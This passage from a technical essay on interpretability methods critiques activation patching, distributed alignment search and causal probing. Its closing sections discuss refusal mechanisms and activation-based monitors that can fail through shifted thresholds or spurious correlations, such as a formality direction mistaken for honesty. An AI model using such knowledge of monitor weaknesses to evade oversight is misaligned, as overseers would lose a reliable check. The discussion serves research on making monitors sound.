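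DAS had a significant positive effect at 4,300 places where whole-state patching had none, even in combination with another part of the sentence. Most of these DAS effects were small, with a median of 4% of the total. Tanyel and Ayvaz recommend reporting the whole-state effect beside every learned one. Where the whole-state effect is near zero, they recommend not treating a learned effect as evidence that the network uses that place.

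Whole-state patching is a useful but imperfect reference. When it replaces the vectors at only some positions, the rest of the run still comes from the original prompt, so the combination can be unnatural too. In Pythia-410m, replacing the vectors at two words had about 120% of the total effect. A small whole-state effect could also come from two real signals that cancel. And a direction can be the wrong one even if its effect matches the whole-state effect, as the misleading direction's effect does exactly in the toy network.

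### A direction fitted to one pair of facts

A successful patch may establish little, as the factual-recall experiment by Makelov and colleagues shows. Distributed alignment search (DAS) can train a direction in an MLP's hidden activations so that patching along it from the last token of "Colosseum" into the last token of "Eiffel Tower" makes GPT-2 XL complete "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Rome". DAS fits the direction's 6,400 components to a single pair of facts.

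With a single pair, there is nearly always a direction that pushes the answer the intended way. For small changes, the effect of the halfway direction is

½ (w·Δ + |w||Δ|)

This is never negative, and it is zero only if w and Δ point in exactly opposite directions or one of them is zero. So what the layer normally does makes almost no difference, as long as its output can influence the answer. A positive value doesn't guarantee that the push is strong enough to change the answer, but in this experiment it often was.

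This supports Wu and colleagues' objection that such a direction may only return the other prompt's answer, since nobody tested it on other facts. Testing it on new landmarks could show whether it represents something more general, such as the city a landmark is in. But success there still wouldn't show that the model uses the direction, because the name-order direction in the layer 8 MLP also worked on held-out prompts. And when Tanyel and Ayvaz tested directions on held-out IOI templates with two names, DAS still exceeded the total effect in all 13 cases.

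Makelov and colleagues found that the nullspace part of each learned direction was consistently similar to the difference between the two subjects' activations. We would expect this from a direction halfway between w and Δ. The gradient w has no nullspace part, because W_out maps the nullspace to zero, so the nullspace part of the halfway direction must come entirely from Δ.

The same geometry helps explain why ROME, a method for editing facts, works even in layers that don't seem to store the fact, as Hase and colleagues had found. ROME adds a matrix to W_out that responds to one direction in the hidden activations and writes one direction to the residual stream. Makelov and colleagues showed that in layers 20 to 35 of GPT-2 XL, these edits closely resemble an intervention along a single direction. When they removed the nullspace part of that direction, the intervention almost completely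 stopped working. Every result was below 0.001 on a score where 1 means that the model assigns the new answer a probability of 1.

An edit doesn't have to use the model's existing pathway to succeed, so a successful edit is poor evidence of where the model stored the original fact. This is not a criticism of ROME as an editing method.

### Maps flexible enough to match any algorithm

IIA, the score that Wu and colleagues prefer, depends on which transformations a method may apply to the activations before patching them. DAS allows only rotations. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proves that, under certain conditions, a method that can use any invertible function can match any network perfectly to any algorithm.

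The conditions include input-injectivity, meaning that different inputs always give different activations, and output-surjectivity, meaning that every possible output can result from some activation. The algorithm must also be deterministic, contain no loops, and give the same answers as the network on the inputs in question.

The first two conditions help at different steps. If each input has its own activation, a flexible enough function can compute any of the algorithm's intermediate values from the activation and store it in a separate coordinate. After a patch changes that coordinate, the inverse function must turn the result back into an activation. Since every output is reachable, the inverse can return an activation that leads to the answer the algorithm predicts. The function between the activations and the coordinates is then carrying out the algorithm, so we learn little about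 the network from a perfect score.

Sutter and colleagues reached an IIA of 100% on the IOI task in language models with random weights, which can't do the task. They also matched the algorithm to the smallest trained Pythia models, which can't do it either. At later training checkpoints, simpler functions were enough to reach a perfect score, so the complexity of the function a model requires may be informative when the score isn't.

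The theorem no longer applies if we restrict the functions, for example to linear ones. But that restriction assumes that models store information linearly, and Sutter and colleagues cite evidence that models store some of it nonlinearly. Without the restriction, they see no principled way to decide how much added complexity a higher score justifies.

A linear restriction doesn't guarantee a faithful explanation either. DAS is linear, yet it found an effective direction in an MLP with random weights. A single direction is also enough to produce the excess over whole-state patching. We should therefore treat linearity as a necessary safeguard for this kind of score, but still test separately whether the network produces the effect.

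### Incomplete changes and collateral damage

Even with a well-chosen direction, an intervention may leave some of the property in place, so the model may use the property even if the effect is small. The intervention may also damage other information, which could fully explain a large effect. Canby, Davies and colleagues (2024) measured both problems in BERT in *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?*

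Canby and colleagues used sentences such as "The boy with the keys locks the door", with the verb hidden. BERT should assign a higher probability to "locks" than to "lock" because "boy" is singular, and it should make no difference whether the other noun, "keys", is singular or plural. An intervention on the subject's grammatical number is complete if it fully changes or removes that information, and selective if it leaves the information about the number of "keys" unchanged. To check both properties, they trained separate probes on other sentences, chosen so that the grammatical numbers of the two nouns were unrelated.

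If an intervention tries to change the subject from singular to plural and the probe then gives "plural" a probability of 80%, the intervention's completeness is 0.8. If the aim is to remove the information instead, the probe should end up at 50% for each option. A probe that still gives "singular" 80% has moved only two fifths of the way from certainty to 50%, so the completeness is 0.4. Selectivity is higher the less the probe's prediction for "keys" changes. Reliability, the overall score, is the harmonic mean of completeness and selectivity, so an intervention that does nothing can't score well by being perfectly selective.

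Every method traded off completeness against selectivity, and none was reliable in all layers. Linear methods worked better in later layers and nonlinear ones in early and middle layers. In every layer, the methods that replaced one value with another were more complete and more reliable than those that removed the information. The removal methods included the repeated projection used in amnesic probing, so we should be more cautious about that study's results, whether or not they show an effect. The more reliable methods also changed BERT's predictions more, which suggests that some effects look small because the intervention was weak.

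The evidence comes from one model and one simple task, and the researchers checked for side effects on only one other property. An intervention could leave the grammatical number of "keys" intact and still damage information about tense or word meaning. The check also relies on probes, which may detect traces of a property that later layers ignore.

### Averages over mixed inputs

An average can hide effects that cancel, and it can also describe none of the inputs well. *An Interpretability Illusion from Population Statistics in Causal Analysis*, an informal research note, describes an SAE feature that seemed important for the IOI task when its effect was averaged over all prompts, but its activations showed that it was involved only in BAB prompts. If removing such a feature lowered the logit difference by 1.2 on BAB prompts and had no effect on ABB prompts, the average drop for an equal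 mixture would be 0.6, which is wrong for both.

The note's second example is a steering vector meant to make a model express support for gun rights. The average result rose smoothly as the researchers increased the vector's strength, but a significant fraction of individual examples moved in the opposite direction.

The film review has a similar split. In one training run, the direction at "cherished" had only 3% of the total effect on the half of the pairs in which the patch came from a positive review. On those pairs, it lowered attention to the word instead of raising it. Nearly all of its effect came from the other half.

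The note recommends reporting the variance of the effects along with their mean. In these examples, the variance would show that something is wrong, but not what is wrong. Someone who tries enough ways of dividing the prompts will eventually find one that, by chance, appears to explain the variance. In the IOI example, the activation pattern supplied a specific explanation, because the feature was inactive on ABB prompts.

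### Which departures from the normal range matter?

We have to know what a model's activations normally look like to tell whether a patch has taken the model outside that range. So we need activation distributions to interpret an intervention, even though they can't establish an effect by themselves.

A few histograms may not be enough to detect unnatural activations. In the toy network, the misleading patch from 5 into 1 gives (3, 2, 1) and the correct one gives (1, 0, 5), and both are unnatural. If we plot each hidden unit separately, only the misleading patch looks abnormal, because its second unit is 2 instead of 0. If we plot projections onto (−1, 1, 1)/√3, which are zero for all real inputs, the misleading patch also gives zero, and only the correct patch looks abnormal, at 2.3.

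We still can't tell from the distribution whether these departures matter, so we need the output weights. Both patched activations give an output of 5, the same as the natural activation (5, 0, 5), so they differ from it only by vectors in the nullspace. By the standard Grant and colleagues use, both departures are harmless for claims about the output.

Makelov and colleagues plotted the MLP's output in GPT-2 small. This is a better check than plotting the hidden activations, because W_out removes the departures that can't affect the output. The patch still moved the layer's output outside its usual range along v_grad.

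But the name movers read the whole residual stream, and the MLP is only one contributor to it. The MLP patch has an FLDD of 46.7%, compared with 111.5% for patching v_grad in the residual stream. If the MLP patch works mainly through v_grad, this suggests that it moves the residual stream only about 40% of the way from one name order to the other. The same patch could therefore look abnormal in a histogram of the MLP's output and normal in a histogram of the residual stream. The abnormal MLP output counts against the claim that the MLP normally supplies the order of the names, but a normal residual stream would be consistent with the name movers responding to that order in their usual way.

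## Which claims can activation distributions support, and what must be added for the rest?

An activation distribution can show what the activations are like on a set of inputs. Claims about what the model does with them need more evidence. The table lists five common claims about a subspace, from easiest to hardest to support.

| Claim | What a distribution contributes | What else the claim requires |
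|---|---|---|
| The information is present | A separation on fresh inputs is enough | Nothing more for presence. Tests with random labels and an untrained network help to show that the model learned it |
| This subspace varies little on these inputs | The measured spread is enough | A scale for "little", such as the spread of other subspaces |
| It is dormant | Real inputs give it similar values | Swaps between real inputs that leave the output almost unchanged, and other values that change it |
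| The model uses it | A candidate, and its normal range | An intervention that changes the output as predicted, and evidence that the network makes the same change itself |
| It is the main route | Which components vary with the property | The share of the total effect that passes through it, and a search for other routes |

If groups of activations separate along a direction, information that distinguishes them is present, but an overlap doesn't show that it is absent, because the groups may separate along another direction. Activation distributions can show that a subspace varies little, but not that it doesn't matter, which depends on the gain. The claim that the model uses a subspace has two requirements because patching the subspace can have an effect that patching the whole layer doesn't have, as with v_MLP.

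### Association, intervention and counterfactual

The computer scientist Judea Pearl divides causal questions into three levels. The first, association, concerns whether A and B occur together. The second, intervention, concerns whether changing A changes B. The third, counterfactuals, concerns whether B would have been different in one particular case if A had been different. Evidence from one level does not establish a claim at a higher one. *Position: Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) applies these levels to a chat model that refuses some requests.

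If the activations at a layer predict whether the model will refuse, refusal is decodable from that layer. This doesn't show that the layer computes refusal, because an earlier layer may influence both its activations and the refusal. If setting the activations to a new value changes how often the model refuses, the intervention affects refusal on the prompts tested. This doesn't show that we have found *the* refusal mechanism, or that the intervention would work on new attempts to get around the model's safeguards. For a counterfactual claim, we take one prompt on which the model complied with a harmful request and ask which change to the activations would have made it refuse. The answer applies to that run and may not apply to others.

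In the table, the first two claims are associations, while dormancy is already a claim about interventions.

A researcher can test a counterfactual claim about a single activation in a transformer by running the same prompt twice and changing that activation the second time. Everything else that feeds into the later layers is identical, so the difference in the logits is the effect of the change. Joshi and colleagues consider counterfactual claims largely unverifiable without controlled supervision, which seems too pessimistic for this case. Claims about concepts are harder to test, such as whether the model would have refused if it had considered the request harmful. Many different changes to the activations could count as "considering it harmful", and they may give different answers.

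Evidence at the right level can also fit several explanations. Joshi and colleagues call a quantity identifiable if the evidence and the stated assumptions leave only one possible value for it. In the toy network, we can't determine from patching alone whether a hidden layer is idle or contains two signals that cancel.

Joshi and colleagues also surveyed 186 claims from 50 interpretability papers and found that 53.5% used wording that could imply a higher level than the method supported. A typical example is describing a patching result as "the circuit" for a behaviour. Excluding cases that rest only on such conventional phrases lowers the figure to 47%. Language models labelled the claims, with some human checks. When seven models classified the same claims with a fixed prompt, their figures ranged from 34% to 66%. The labels for individual words are also inconsistent. The survey counts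 "encodes" as a third-level claim, but a checklist in the same paper lists "X encodes Y" as an example of an association. The survey is therefore better evidence that the field's vocabulary is ambiguous than that half of its claims are overstated, and they warn against using it to judge whether findings are reliable.

### Stating the assumptions behind a causal claim

In *Position: Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims*, Lin and Liu (2026) want authors who make causal claims to list the conditions under which their results support those claims. They name three for activation patching: the patched components account for all the causal pathways, the patch does not activate dormant parallel pathways, and the score reflects the property of interest.

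Most of the dispute over v_MLP is about two of these assumptions: that the patch did not activate a dormant pathway, and that the fractional logit difference decrease was the right score. If the earlier papers on subspace patching had stated both, readers would have known what to check.

Under Lin and Liu's proposal, authors would state in the abstract whether they make a causal claim and, if so, what strategy supports it. The main text would have a numbered section of assumptions, with reasons to believe each one. For every core assumption, authors would provide a test, an analysis of what happens if it is false, or a description of the result that would count against it. They would also discuss how their conclusions would change if the main assumptions failed. The proposal doesn't require any particular theory of causation and exempts papers that make no causal claims.

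A review of ten papers, conducted to show that the field needs to state its identification assumptions, found that none had a section on them, although six discussed some. Five papers used a validation score, such as how well a circuit reproduces the model's behaviour, as causal support without separately stating the assumptions, and three did so in part. The 2024 version of the paper by Makelov and colleagues and the causal probing study by Canby and colleagues kept validation separate from the assumptions. Both are about how methods fail.

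A second review, of 30 papers, also found no section on assumptions, but its two coders worked from titles, abstracts and basic details such as the venue, so they couldn't have found a section in the main text. The finding about missing sections therefore rests on the ten papers, which Lin and Liu chose by hand and one person coded. The second review also counted 19 to 26 papers that used a validation score in place of assumptions, depending on how disagreements between the coders were settled.

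They also misdescribe some of those papers. They write that Makelov and colleagues assumed the patched subspace was the only cause of the effect, but the paper's main argument was that a successful patch can be misleading about this. They also write that Huang and colleagues treated single neurons as the right causal units, but that study patched groups of neurons and found that no single neuron changed an answer.

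These problems weaken the review more than the proposal. Every causal claim relies on assumptions, and a reader can't assess the claim without knowing them. Lin and Liu acknowledge that such sections could become boilerplate. Requiring researchers to name a result that would count against each assumption should help, because that is harder to do without thinking about the experiment.

### Features of the activations and features of the model

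Some researchers think the problem starts with the choice of which directions to study, before anyone makes a causal claim. In 2025, the AI safety organisation Apollo Research argued in *Activation space interpretability may be doomed* that methods that look only at activations will probably find "features of the activations", which help describe how the activations vary, instead of "features of the model", which the model's later computations use. It mainly criticised sparse autoencoders, principal component analysis and the study of individual neurons.

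One of its examples involves four objects: a blue square, a red square, a blue circle and a red circle. Suppose later layers read colour and shape separately. A sparse autoencoder with four features will learn one for each object, because then only one feature is active at a time, while separate features for colour and shape would require two active features. The autoencoder describes the activations well but divides them up differently from the model.

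We can make the argument stricter by giving two different models the same activations. The first number is 1 for blue and −1 for red, and the second is 1 for square and −1 for circle. In one model, later layers read the two numbers separately. In the other, they compute max(0, h₁ + h₂ − 1), which is 1 for the blue square and 0 for the other three objects. No analysis of the activations can distinguish the models, because the activations are identical. But later layers use "colour" as a feature in the first model and only "blue square" in the second.

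Another example is a layer of ten neurons that approximates x². The output depends on only one direction in the ten-dimensional activation space, and the activations alone don't identify that direction. A reader of the essay looked for it with principal component analysis and found that the second component came fairly close to x², though it didn't help explain the network. Another reader pointed out that the gradient of the output with respect to the activations gives the direction exactly, but that gradient depends on the output weights.

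In a matrix with a single output, the important direction is easy to find from the weights, so the essay also describes a hypothetical layer of 40,000 neurons that computes 80,000 functions, each spread over ten neurons. The functions must share neurons, so their subspaces overlap, and each subspace may contain only one direction that later layers use. The unused directions could still look meaningful to a person because they would be active on inputs related to the same function.

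Readers made three main replies. The first was that researchers can test the features they find by intervening on them, or by checking whether the same method finds equally good features after they shuffle the labels or randomise the model's weights. The second was that a layer's activations are still a good place to start, because the model computed them and they contain the information its prediction depends on. The third was that people may find "red square" a useful description even if the model processes "red" and "square" separately.

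Apollo Research answered that anyone who uses later computations to choose features has accepted its argument, which was about studying activations in isolation. The activations of individual neurons already describe everything in the layer without error. The hard part of finding a useful description is identifying the combinations that the model uses, which requires information about later computations. Apollo Research also agreed with a commenter that it had no conclusive argument against starting with activations.

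The example with two models proves that we can't determine from activations which features a model uses, but in a trained model they can still be good evidence. Training adjusts earlier layers according to what later layers do with their output, so what a layer represents strongly is more likely to matter than a random direction. This fits the finding by Huang and colleagues that neurons that responded strongly to a concept had larger effects than random ones. How reliable this evidence is has to be tested, and the answer may differ between layers and tasks.

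### Don't we already know the weights?

The strongest objection is that a transformer's weights give the complete equations for its output, whereas economists can't look up the equations that govern an economy. Activations and weights together should therefore determine every causal effect.

In principle, this is correct. Let h be the activation we want to change, and let r be everything else that the later layers receive on the same prompt. If F stands for the rest of the model, the effect of replacing h with h* is

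F(h*, r) − F(h, r)

The weights give us F, and a normal run gives us h and r. Nothing is left to estimate.

But the argument requires the full activations, and a histogram shows only their projections onto one direction. Suppose a later neuron computes max(0, h₁ + h₂). Raising h₁ from 0 to 1 adds 1 to the neuron's output if h₂ is 0, and nothing if h₂ is −5. We can't predict the effect from the weights and a histogram of h₁, because we also need to know h₂ on the same prompt.

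Even on this argument, activations alone are not enough, because the two models that read colour and shape differently have the same activations and differ only in their weights. Using the weights to compute F(h*, r) is also an intervention, since activation patching is the same calculation. Weights and interventions are therefore two ways of getting the same missing information. Weights have an advantage when algebra can answer the question for all values at once, as with the nullspace of W_out.

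A single effect is easy to compute because it takes one run of the later layers. A claim about every possible value is much harder to establish when algebra can't settle it. Many nonlinear components may respond to a direction in the residual stream, and even if a thousand patches have no effect, a patch with some other value might.

Finding the main route, meaning the smallest set of attention heads that reproduces a behaviour, is harder still. GPT-2 small has 144 heads, which can form about 2 × 10⁴³ sets, too many to test. *Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization* (2025) describes this search as intractable, so researchers use approximations. *Certified Circuits* (2026) cites evidence that one common approximate method finds markedly different circuits when researchers paraphrase the prompts that define the behaviour. Formal verification can prove that a given circuit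 matches the model, but the work described in *Certified Circuits* does this only for small changes to the input.

There may also be no single main route, as when a model holds two copies of a signal and either one is enough. Someone who knew the weights would see this redundancy but still couldn't single out one copy as the main route.

Weights also don't come divided into meaningful parts. In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) try to find such parts in a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters by writing each weight matrix as a sum of matrices of the form uvᵀ. Given an activation x, such a matrix outputs (v·x)u, so it reads the projection onto v and writes along u. If x is orthogonal to v, the matrix contributes nothing on that input. Which weights matter therefore depends on the activations, and vice versa. *Weights Read and Write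 Features* (2026) uses the same form and describes each part by what it reads, what it writes and when it is active.

Bushnaq and colleagues train the parts so that only a few are necessary on any input and the rest can be removed, fully or partly, in any combination. They can't test every combination, so they search for the removals that do the most damage. This test is demanding but still approximate, even though they know every weight exactly.

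The toy network shows that more computing power alone wouldn't solve the problem. Everyone in the dispute knows all six of the network's weights, yet two correct descriptions of it remain. Weights determine how a change will affect the output, but not which description of the network we should prefer.

### How to test a claim of dormancy

A claim that a subspace is dormant is specific enough to test step by step. Suppose a component's activation has projections s and u onto two orthogonal directions, and the model's output is

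y = 3s + max(0, 4u − 2)

On real prompts, s is 1 for one group and −1 for the other, while u stays between −0.1 and 0.1 for both. We suspect the direction for u is dormant.

| Step | Result in the example | What we learn |
|---|---|---|
| Compare its spread with that of random directions | u varies by at most 0.2, while most other directions in the plane include part of s and vary much more | Real inputs hardly differ along it |
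| Estimate its gain at real activations | 0, because 4u − 2 is never above −1.6 | Small changes have no effect |
| Patch in values from other real inputs | Moving u from −0.1 to 0.1 leaves y unchanged | Its normal variation doesn't matter |
| Patch in larger values | u = 0.4 has no effect, but u = 1 adds 2 to y | It is connected to the output |
| Patch the whole component | Moving s from −1 to 1 adds 6 to y | The component matters, through another direction |

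If we had stopped after the third step, we couldn't have told whether the direction was dormant or disconnected. The gradient would not have helped, since it is zero at every real activation. We would also have missed the effect if we had only doubled or quadrupled the largest normal value, because the output starts to change at u = 0.5, five times that value.

The first step needs a fair comparison. In *Gluing Local Contexts into Global Meaning*, Grant and Wang (2026) studied the 20 directions along which a model's activations differ most between paraphrases of the same sentence. To check whether this subspace was dormant, they compared its spread with the average for five random subspaces. They then removed each subspace and tested how often the model could still recall facts.

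| Measure | GPT-2 | Mistral-7B | Llama-2-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spread relative to random subspaces | 2.5 times | 6.6 times | 5.6 times |
| Recall, nothing removed | 15.0% | 46.7% | 47.3% |
| Recall, paraphrase subspace removed | 2.0% | 0.0% | 4.7% |
| Recall, random subspace removed | 7.5% | 47.0% | 48.7% |

Grant and Wang conclude that this is the least dormant subspace they measured, and their results for the two larger models show that removing it is very damaging. They describe the random subspaces as matched in variance, but if those subspaces had been matched on the measured activations, the spreads would have been about equal. The random subspaces evidently varied less, so removing them probably disturbed the activations less too. In a separate experiment on individual coordinates, Grant and Wang report that the controls had only 13–53% of the total variability of the coordinates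 under study.

Swapping a subspace's values between real inputs would test directly whether it is dormant. Removing it isn't the right test, because removing even a dormant subspace can do damage. To use activation spread as evidence, one could compare the subspace with random subspaces that have the same variance on ordinary text, measuring all of them on the prompts of interest. If it varies much less than the others on those prompts, it is a good candidate for being dormant on this task.

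The researcher should swap real values both within and between groups, look at the individual effects as well as their average, and decide beforehand how small an effect counts as "almost no difference". Moving activations the same distance along random directions gives a useful scale for judging the size of these effects.

Comparison with random directions is even more important for the larger values. A big enough push along almost any connected direction will change a model's output, so finding an effect is not very informative. It is more useful to report how far beyond its normal range the subspace must be pushed to change the output, and whether a random direction would need a larger push. Activations may also reach that range on other inputs, so a finding of dormancy applies only to the kind of prompt tested.

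Patching the whole component then shows whether the network itself produces an effect there. If the whole component has no effect either, it may do nothing on the task, or it may contain signals that cancel each other out.

For the rowspace part of v_MLP, Makelov and colleagues took most of these steps, but they did not compare the spread with that of random subspaces or set a threshold for dormancy in advance. Their results support the claim that the direction normally contributes little, but it is a matter of judgement whether an effect of 13.5% is small enough to call the direction dormant.

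### A five-stage method on GPT-2 small

Munigety proposes a longer procedure that starts before anyone has found a feature and ends with a working monitor. Its stages are stating hypotheses in advance, extracting candidate features, testing their effects by intervention, checking whether the results hold when the inputs change, and measuring how well the features would work in deployment. So far, Munigety has tried it on only one real model, GPT-2 small, and one task, indirect object identification.

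The intervention stage worked well for attention heads. Patching identified the same main heads that Wang and colleagues had found, and the most important head recovered about as much of the model's preference on reworded prompts as on the original ones (0.96 and 1.02, where 1 is full recovery). The sparse autoencoder's features had only partial effects, which weakened further on reworded prompts. A study that stopped at the second stage would have reported ten excellent name features and missed both problems.

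The later checks also showed limits in how Munigety had chosen the features. The fifteen most selective features explained only 31% of the variance in the activations, while the whole autoencoder explained 99.7%. When Munigety tested eight new names, the most active feature for each name was one of three that were not among the ten chosen earlier. One of these three responded to Anna, Mark, Tim and Kate. The features that seemed important therefore depended on the names Munigety had used to find them.

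Stating hypotheses in advance added less than it could have. One hypothesis allowed for the features to be necessary, to contribute or to have no effect, so no result could have contradicted it.

The deployment stage is the least convincing. Munigety imagines a company that uses a model to draft replies to customers and wants to catch drafts addressed to the wrong person. Under assumed costs, the monitor reduces the expected loss from $1,000 to $8.96 per thousand queries. But Munigety tested whether the features could distinguish prompts in which a name was the right answer from prompts that did not contain the name, not whether they could detect the model's mistakes. The model made no mistakes on the original test prompts, so there were none to detect. The estimated saving therefore has no experimental support.

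### When correlation is enough

To detect something, a reliable correlation is enough. A monitor for prompts about a certain person works if it flags the right prompts, whether or not the model uses the direction the monitor reads. The features in Munigety's study were good detectors on reworded prompts, even though removing them had less effect on those prompts. Steering, by contrast, works only if moving the activations changes the output.

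A detector still depends on new inputs resembling those used to build it. The mildest failure is that the threshold no longer fits. In Munigety's tests, the false alarm rate rose from 1% on the original prompts to 3% with new places and objects and 4% with reworded sentences. The AUROC stayed at 1 throughout, which means only that some threshold would have separated the groups perfectly.

Small changes like these matter when the monitor's target is rare. Suppose the target occurs in 20 of every 1,000 inputs and the monitor catches all 20. A false-alarm rate of 1% produces about 10 false alarms, so 67% of the alarms are correct. A rate of 4% produces about 39, so only 34% are correct. A new threshold could fix this, but choosing one requires labelled examples of the new inputs.

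A worse failure occurs when the direction tracks something that only happened to correlate with the target. Joshi and colleagues give the example of honesty and formality. If every honest text in the training data is formal and every dishonest one is informal, a direction for formality separates the two groups perfectly. On new texts in which honesty and formality are unrelated, its AUROC for honesty falls to 0.5. If the new dishonest texts are all formal and the honest ones are all informal, it falls to 0. Changing the threshold cannot fix this, and no one could have seen the problem in the original histograms.

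Interventions can help if the monitor is supposed to predict the model's own behaviour. Suppose a direction carries the signal that makes a model refuse. New prompts that lead to refusal by the same route must move the activations along that direction, but they need not move them along a direction that merely correlates with refusal. The model might also refuse by another route, which the monitor would miss.

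If the monitor is supposed to detect a property of the text, evidence that the model uses the direction is less useful than tests on examples that break the likely correlations, such as formal lies and informal truths.
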